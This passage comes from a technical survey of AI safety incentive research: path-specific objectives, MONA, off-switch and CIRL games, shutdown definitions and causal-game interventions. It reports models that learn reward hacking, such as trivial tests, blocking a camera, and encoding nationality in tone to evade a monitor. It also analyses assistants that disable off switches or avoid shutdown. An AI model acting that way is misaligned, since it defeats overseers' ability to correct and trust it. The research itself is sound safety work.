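Even with better advice, the reward still depends on what the system does to the rater. Another approach is to change the objective so that it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Its diagram is a twin network, which has an actual and a hypothetical copy of the world, as in the counterfactual agent's diagram. The two copies share their exogenous variables, so they differ only because of the system's action.

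Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use a twin network to model a system that predicts share prices. Suppose it predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless. If enough investors trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system gets full reward for being accurate. Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017 that such a system should instead be rewarded for its accuracy in a hypothetical world where nobody reads the prediction. In the twin network, no path leads from the actual share price to the reward, so the system cannot gain by making its prediction come true.

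Two remedies for manipulation use the preferences the user would have in the hypothetical world. An impact measure subtracts a penalty that depends on how far the user's actual preferences have moved from these. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the user held these preferences, instead of applying a penalty.

The recommender from earlier illustrates the difference. Its polarising post gets clicks from 70% of users but polarises three quarters of them, while the neutral post gets clicks from 50% and leaves opinions moderate. Suppose it can also show an astronomy post, which 60% of users click and which gives 40% of users a lasting interest in the subject. If nobody's interests changed, 55% would still click it. In the hypothetical world, the recommender shows the neutral post. The impact penalty is half the proportion of users whose opinions or interests change.

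| Post | Click rate | Users changed | Click rate minus penalty | Click rate with opinions and interests as in the hypothetical world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Polarising | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.4 |
| Astronomy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

An ordinary recommender shows the polarising post. Under the path-specific objective, the neutral post scores 0.5 and the polarising post 0.4, because users with moderate opinions rarely click on the polarising post. The astronomy post scores higher than both. It still gives many users a new interest, but the objective doesn't count the extra clicks this brings.

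With the impact measure, the recommender shows the neutral post and withholds the astronomy post, so fewer users discover a new interest. Ward, Everitt and colleagues identify this as a general problem. Because the penalty depends on the user's preferences, the system still has an instrumental control incentive on them, but it now gains by keeping those preferences as they would otherwise have been. The effect is worse if the designers measure change from the user's original tastes instead of from the tastes the user would have in a hypothetical world. The system could then gain by shielding users from anything that might change their original tastes, including their friends' influence.

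Ward, Everitt and colleagues write that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence". *The Reasons that Agents Act* supports the claim about path-specific objectives by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A path-specific objective removes such paths, so an agent that maximises it cannot be manipulative in any sense that requires intent.

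### Path-specific objectives over many steps

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the environment for which a reward is hard to specify and where deliberate influence can easily do harm. One example is a person's political beliefs, which designers may have no acceptable way to rank. Another is the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence deliberately.

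The designers divide the state into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, and choose a default action. They evaluate any other action by calculating the total reward if Z developed as it would under the default while S responded to the action being evaluated. In the diagram, this removes every arrow into Z from the agent's actions and from S. No path then leads from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

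The value that designers use for Z must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive will return. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to choose it:

- **Policy baseline:** Simulate what would happen to Z under a trusted policy. This is the most principled option but requires a good model of the whole system.
- **State baseline:** Use a rule for how Z usually changes by itself.
- **Fixed state:** Assume that Z stays as it is now.

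Several remedies for reward tampering fit this scheme if we treat the reward function as the delicate state. For example, current-reward optimisation uses a fixed state, and the counterfactual agent uses a policy baseline.

In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long path, because pushing them would not count toward its objective. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, however, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider this flexibility an advantage. But because the agent is indifferent to the person's position, it would also have no reason to pull them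 out.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method in a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Each recommender learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the most successful ones replaced the least successful. This replacement favours recommenders that make their users easier to predict. They therefore applied the path-specific objective at this stage, treating users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as robust.

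Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and loyalty developed as before. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they showed users the same topics more often.

A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to do harm. This fails if, for example, the posts that most interest a user also radicalise that user. The objective would still favour those posts, because they would get clicks even if the user's opinions did not change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that stability is hard to prove and that earlier remedies relied on it without acknowledging this. Designers could add an impact measure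 to limit the drift, but that would bring back the incentive to keep people's tastes from changing.

The method also requires more knowledge than designers usually have. They must decide which parts of the state are delicate, which is partly a moral question, and observe those parts at least partly, which is difficult for beliefs. Over several steps, designers generally cannot learn from experiments alone what the reward would have been if Z alone had developed differently. They can calculate it in a simulation, but elsewhere they need further assumptions. Ward, Everitt and colleagues cite work by Carroll and others that used records of users' interactions to infer how recommendations change users' preferences, but only in a toy environment.

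### Withholding credit for later consequences

Path-specific objectives require designers to name the variables that an agent should not exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that does not require such a list. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

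maximise rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The agent can still learn to take actions that bring benefits much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why those actions are useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. In the diagram, MONA removes every path from an action to later rewards, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. Like the approval agents that collected apples, the agent can still gain by influencing the approval for its current action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

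Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. The first two settings used two-step tasks to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, with identical rewards for both methods.

In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The program passed these tests but did badly on a held-out set. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but better on the held-out ones.

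MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests but did not directly reward thorough ones, because the rating did not measure coverage. The result probably depended on the model's existing tendency to write reasonable tests.

In the loan application task, the model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the text. The "correct" decisions were deliberately biased and always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

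The model from ordinary training exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It conveyed nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

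This experiment shows that a model can learn to hide information from a monitor, but not that the monitor's penalty caused it to do so. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

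In a small grid, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA, the agent pushed in only one. The researchers produced the approval by calculating the best policy for the intended reward and scoring each action by how much it would help that policy. This shows that the method works with an overseer who already knows the right behaviour. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task reliably, but even with large errors it performed well without hacking at some planning horizon.

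MONA does not rule out multi-step hacking. An action that gets high approval for other reasons may happen to set up a hack that the agent can then complete in one step. MONA also does nothing to discourage the single-step hack that the program-writing task allowed, which was to special-case the tests, as in the earlier coding example. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recommend choosing steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

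### What the overseer may look at

MONA's benefits depend on the overseer judging an action without seeing its results. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen copy to make decisions that earned more reward.

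Getting the approval from a better forecaster can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to estimate how well a loan decision will score. Traders may notice the hidden clue to nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the rewritten text without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

This restriction conflicts with a natural defence against misleading work, which is to see how the work turns out before rating it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. In the summary example, a rater who saw that the missing information had led to a bad decision would no longer approve of the confident version. But rewarding an agent for consequences also gives it a reason to find multi-step strategies that make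 those consequences look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prefer to exclude outcomes from the approval and use scalable oversight against single-step hacks, which relies on helpers that the system may have an incentive to mislead.

The restriction also limits performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. The method can still improve on human performance. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said in 2025 that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA, and recommended more monitoring first. They intended MONA for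 systems whose strategies people can no longer understand or check.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies the camera task when the approval comes from a trained model. Heath first checked the original results for neural network agents using data that the MONA researchers had released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. This confirms the published figures but is not an independent replication, because Heath did not repeat the full training.

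In the new experiments, one classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking. The difference between the two was used as the approval. The best of these agents never hacked but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training, as the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to hack it either, so we cannot tell from these runs whether learned approval is safe. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognise it.

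## Does uncertainty about what people want make an AI system defer to them?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a form of direct learning, treats what a person says and does as evidence about what they want, whereas reward modelling and MONA turn a person's judgement into reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a system's values with a person's. They and others then asked whether a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let people switch it off.

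### One utility that only the person knows

In a CIRL game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person observes θ. The assistant knows only how probable each value of θ is, but it sees what the person does. In a multi-agent diagram, θ has an arrow into every utility node and an information link to each of the person's decisions, but no link to the assistant's. Later work calls such models assistance games.

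Because the person and the assistant share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning. In one example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips. An assistant that starts with all values of θ equally likely, and assumes the person is working as they would alone, then estimates θ at about 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. The total reward is 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If the person makes one of each instead, the assistant makes 50 of each and the total is 51. So working as one would alone is not always the best way to teach, even when the assistant expects it.

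In the diagram of reward modelling, a path runs from the person's feedback to the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person's preferences, θ, determine the reward directly and no arrow leads into θ, which is why direct learning guards against tampering. But the person's actions, such as pressing an off switch, also change the world, so the diagram still allows the system an incentive to influence those actions as a means to more reward (an instrumental control incentive).

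### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case. An assistant considering an action can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the assistant off. Suppose the action is worth 4 to the person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and only the person knows which.

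| Assistant's choice | Payoff if the action is good | Payoff if it is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly rational person | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |

In general, let U be the value of the action and π(U) the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here Δ is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason that information has value, since a rational person's choice reveals whether the action is good.

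The result depends on the link from θ to the person's decision. If the person allowed the action with a fixed probability p, regardless of the action's value, deferring would be worth only 0.4p, and the assistant would do better to act. With the link, the command carries information about θ, so the diagram admits a response incentive on the command.

### People who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

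0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e.

Deferring is worth less than the 0.4 from acting when the person's error rate e exceeds about 0.45, so in this example the person need only be slightly better than a coin toss. If each request takes up time worth 0.5 to the person, this limit falls to about 0.34. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds such a penalty for asking to the model. It also proves that deferring to a person who sometimes errs is never the best choice for an assistant with no uncertainty.

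Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the case where the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override).

π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and an override is a decision against the assistant's best guess. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if overrides were random. Deference therefore needs both uncertainty and a person whose choices track the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumption of a normal distribution and proves that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

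Refusing to defer can be the right behaviour. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. More generally, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. Designers therefore have to trade off a robot's obedience against the value it provides to people.

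### Uncertainty that shrinks with learning

As an assistant learns what a person wants, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. The table shows the same calculation as the assistant grows more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfectly rational person | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
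|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 0.01 |

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The reply is that an assistant with accurate beliefs would be right to stop deferring. If the assistant is 99% confident and the person errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth about 3.76 and acting is worth 3.91, so the person would be better off if the assistant acted.

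Designers could try to keep the assistant uncertain, but that makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The assistant can also do better by not deferring if it has a more accurate source of information than the person's choice. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 1.96 at the original odds. If the assistant could judge the action from the person's records with an error rate of 5%, disabling the switch and deciding from the records would be worth 2.18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the person's choice is the only source of information.

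### When the assistant's model is wrong

The reply about accurate beliefs fails if the assistant is 99% confident that an action is good but actions like it are good only 60% of the time. If the person errs 5% of the time, the assistant will act without deferring and get an average payoff of 0.4, whereas deferring would have given it 2.18.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single sign error can make an assistant ignore a person's recommendation. In his game, the assistant chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the assistant's formula to 2 + 52θ. The assistant then values the risky option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person recommends and whatever it has inferred about θ. In half of these cases, or 5%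 of the total, θ is 1 and the person loses 50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty assistant has no reason to follow it. If designers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can recommend the safe option and shut down any assistant that ignores the advice, for an average of 0.9. But an assistant that knows about the override may avoid the states in which the person can use it. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working assistant shut down. A reward equal to what the assistant expects to get by continuing would remove its reason to resist, but it would still avoid the shutdown button for even a tiny gain.

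Milli and colleagues study how a robot could detect that its model is wrong. In one method, the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the person's orders. Carey objects that this check fails if the robot cannot tell two actions apart, since it may think its predictions are perfect while always carrying out the worse action.

None of this contradicts the theorem about the off-switch game, which assumes that the assistant's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that people need a shutdown command precisely when the designers' other assumptions have failed. He recommends a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, and incentives that give the system no reason to remove the module. He thinks a CIRL framework could accommodate this.

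The assistant's model of the person can also be wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) analyses an assistant and a person who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A person who wants shape A must place the next block at the side, while a person who wants shape B can place it at the side or on top. A standard assistant assumes that someone who wants B chooses between these two moves at random. If it starts with probability b for shape A, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the assistant completes shape B whatever the person does.

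Lazarski and Fisac's assistant instead treats each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that would leave no doubt, so the assistant concludes that a person who puts it at the side wants A. They prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step for one class of assistance games.

It is also a mistake for an assistant to expect signals from a person who is not sending any. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a person who teaches paired with an assistant that takes actions literally does better than a person who acts without trying to teach paired with an assistant that expects teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their assistant gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. People may also still be discovering what they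 like. According to *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant that ignores this can do worse than no assistant.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. It proves that, for a very wide class of models of the person, arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour, the discount rate or the model of the environment can rule out any guarantee that the inferred function is accurate. This is a worst-case result, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which better models of the person led to smaller errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the more basic objection that people cannot rank every pair of outcomes. If so, no single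 value of θ describes what they want.

### Private information

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code to delete a person's files. The person knows the operating system's version, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

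| Operating system | Payoff from legacy code | Payoff from modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same thing.

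If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person knows, always deferring is optimal. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and the expected payoff is 1. When the person sees the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. In some games where the assistant can send messages, adding one more possible message changes the best strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

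The problem can be avoided if the assistant can report everything it has observed, because always deferring is then optimal again. Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person can be a problem even if the assistant does so only when this raises the person's expected payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about. They also consider a person who does not take the assistant's strategy into account. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep them less informed.

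### Finding good strategies

These results describe the best possible pair of strategies, which may be very hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even in their one-step game, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the search by proving that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the assistant's beliefs about θ. Earlier experiments typically used about ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant in a version of Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

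*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds, where only the person sees each round's value of θ. It gives efficient learning algorithms for both players. With these algorithms, the players' average reward over time reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall per round from that level shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/2) if the players agree on a code in advance. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee requires the person to follow the prescribed algorithm too, and it does not cover preferences that change in response to earlier rounds.

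### Defining human control

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that AI systems should be corrigible. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, does not manipulate its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they are broken, and keeps these properties in any new systems it creates. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn much of this into precise definitions using a structural causal influence model. Their diagram contains the path

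D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

The system's first decision, D₁, may influence whether the person asks it to shut down, H. Its second decision, D₂, responds to the request. S records whether the system and any agents it has created shut down, and U is the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, meaning that it would shut down whenever the person asked.
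- It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutting down has higher expected utility than continuing.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0.

Without the third condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable system always gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. This requirement is weak by itself, because an assistant in the off-switch game that disables its switch and acts also meets it, giving the person an expected utility of 0.4.

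A system is "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This does not require constant supervision, and it is enough to benefit the person if the system is also cautious, but it leaves the person with less control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they need and then does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot is shutdown aligned because it shuts down at the right times, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would serve them worse than shutting down would.

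Alex Turner calls a system non-obstructive if it would still do at least as well as shutdown if the person's values changed and their behaviour changed with them. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

### Which algorithms meet the definitions

Carey and Everitt use these definitions to compare four algorithms. A "weakly instructable" system obeys every request it actually receives but might disobey in situations that do not arise.

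| Algorithm | How it works | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Compensates the system for shutdown so that it neither seeks nor avoids the request | Weakly shutdown instructable | Indifference keeps the person vigilant; the system can still obey whatever it did earlier; shutdown is always harmless |
| Causal indifference | Prepares for both possible requests as if it could not affect which one comes | Shutdown instructable | Indifference ensures vigilance and caution; some obedient policy exists |
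| CIRL | Maximises the person's utility while learning what it is | Shutdown aligned | The system has learned the person's values, knows what they observed and controls its own shutdown; the person never asks needlessly |
| Constrained optimisation | Maximises any objective subject to the three conditions | Shutdown instructable | Some policy satisfies the conditions; designers can specify them |

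Utility indifference gives the system no reason to prepare for a shutdown request, so it may create other agents that ignore such a request. Causal indifference corrects this with a path-specific objective that removes the influence of the system's first decision on the request. Neither method gives the system a reason to keep the person properly informed, so one has to assume that the person is vigilant.

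CIRL guarantees alignment but not obedience. However, Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, shutdown aligned system must be weakly shutdown instructable if its decision determines whether it shuts down, it does not always shut down, and it is suitably uncertain about the person's values. These conditions can hold alongside those in the table when the system learns the person's values from their instructions, as in the off-switch game. If the system can learn those values from other sources, it may be aligned without being obedient.

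Constrained optimisation, which Carey and Everitt introduce, has the strongest guarantee but is the hardest to apply. The definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function, and designers who had that function could simply have the system maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as penalising actions with large or irreversible effects and having AI advisers debate a plan's merits. Even shutdown needs a definition, because abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

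### Corrigibility without uncertainty

An assistant that treats its goal as settled gains nothing from a person's corrections. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, but does not prove, that this is the normal case for AI agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a result by Elliott Thornley about such agents. If an agent has transitive preferences that do not depend on which options are available, and it prefers what it expects without shutdown to what it expects with shutdown, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. The paper questions whether this result shows that the shutdown problem is catastrophically difficult.

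Two proposals from 2025 aim for corrigibility without relying on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) modifies the agent's goal so that it scores each action by the reward it would predict if it could prevent updates to its goal without losing reward. The agent pursues this score myopically. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if its goal stays the same and 6 if its designers change it, and preventing the change reduces the reward by 1. An ordinary agent prevents the change and gets 9. After the transformation, allowing the change scores 10 and preventing it scores 9, so the agent allows it. Hudson reports that such goals produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, through prompts, in language models.

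*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses several utilities in a strict order of priority, covering matters such as keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible actions. The paper proves that a small set of these utilities guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the game that Garber and colleagues introduced, and extends the approach to many steps. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts this approach, which does not require the agent to be uncertain about what people want, with the original off-switch game.

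Training might also produce deference without uncertainty or a specially designed goal. *The Veto Variable* discusses AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance. The paper concedes that its own conjecture holds only if deference learned this way does not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

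## How can a diagram show what an agent's behaviour adapts to?

A system may obey a shutdown command because it gains by obeying or because training left it with a fixed habit. Only the first kind of obedience would change if the rewards changed. An ordinary influence diagram does not show this difference because it has no node for the agent's policy, which the analyst works out separately. Hammond and colleagues add policy nodes, which let an analyst trace how a policy depends on rewards, the environment and other agents' policies.

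### Mechanism nodes

A mechanised diagram gives every ordinary node an extra parent, called its mechanism node. The mechanism node stands for the decision rule if the ordinary node is a decision, and for the probability table if it is a chance or utility node. Arrows from other mechanism nodes into a decision rule show what the agent takes into account when it chooses that rule.

In the audit game, the AI system's decision rule is the probability g that it games its task, and the developer's decision rule is the probability a that the developer audits. Arrows point to the AI's rule from the developer's rule and from the table for the AI's own utility. No arrow points to it from the developer's utility, because an AI that knows how often the developer audits gains nothing from also knowing the developer's utility.

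A rationality relation specifies which decision rules an agent might choose for each setting of the mechanisms that influence it. If both sides choose best responses, the relations in the audit game are as follows:

- The AI always games if a is below 0.5, never games if a is above 0.5, and may choose any g if a is exactly 0.5.
- The developer never audits if g is below 0.2, always audits if g is above 0.2, and may choose any a if g is exactly 0.2.

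These are relations rather than functions because an indifferent agent has more than one best response. Other relations can describe less rational agents, such as one that accepts any rule whose expected utility is close enough to the maximum.

The two decision rules in the audit game depend on each other, so the arrows between them form a cycle. Ordinary nodes cannot form a cycle, because one event cannot be both a cause and an effect of another. Among mechanisms, a cycle represents conditions that must hold at the same time, like two equations with two unknowns. A solution is a set of decision rules that satisfies all of these conditions. Here the only solution is a = 0.5 and g = 0.2, which is the game's equilibrium. Other games have several solutions or none, so Hammond and colleagues answer a causal question with a set of results, one for each solution.

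### Changes before and after agents choose their policies

Agents can take a pre-policy intervention into account. In a mechanised diagram, this kind of intervention changes a mechanism node, so its effects can spread to the decision rules. Agents cannot adapt to a post-policy intervention, which changes an ordinary node.

Suppose the AI's payoff for undetected gaming rises from 3 to 5. The expected payoff from gaming is then −a + 5(1 − a) = 5 − 6a, which equals the payoff of 1 from honest work when a is two thirds. The table shows how the result depends on who can adapt.

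| | Audit rate | Gaming rate | Undetected gaming | AI's expected utility | Developer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 1 | −1 |
| Neither adapts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 1.2 | −1 |
| Both adapt | 0.67 | 0.2 | 6.7% | 1 | −1 |
| Only the AI adapts | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 2 | −3 |

The AI gains 0.2 if the policies are already fixed, but if both sides adapt, more frequent audits cancel this gain. The gaming rate stays at 0.2 because it depends on the developer's costs, which have not changed. Undetected gaming becomes less common, even though it is now more rewarding.

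*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction between mechanism interventions and ordinary interventions in terms of repeated interaction. A mechanism intervention applies in every round, so the agents can learn about it and adapt. An ordinary intervention changes a single round after learning has finished. For a trained AI system, this is roughly the difference between changing the training environment and making one unexpected change after training ends.

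### Changes that only some agents know about

The table's last row mixes the two kinds of intervention, since the AI can adapt to the change but the developer cannot. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They prove that any intervention in a causal game can be broken down into four basic interventions: fixing an ordinary node, fixing a mechanism node, adding an ordinary node and removing an ordinary node.

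They also prove that, whichever interventions each agent knows about, an analyst can arrange basic interventions in a sequence so that each agent's view of the game matches the game at some stage of the sequence. The analyst works through the sequence and fixes each agent's policy at the stage that matches its view. The order matters because a later intervention can undo or replace an earlier one.

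The last row also assumes the AI knows that the developer doesn't know about the change. If the AI thought the developer had adapted too, it would have no reason to game more than a fifth of the time.

An example from Mishra and colleagues shows how much can depend on such details. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each get one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. Only Alice learns that both will now go free if both cooperate. Mishra and colleagues assume that she then chooses at random while Bob still defects, so the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5. The added reward makes the outcome worse, but only because Alice treats the options as equally good. Under the new payoffs, defecting never gives her a longer sentence than cooperating and gives her a shorter one if Bob defects, so a cautious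 Alice would defect.

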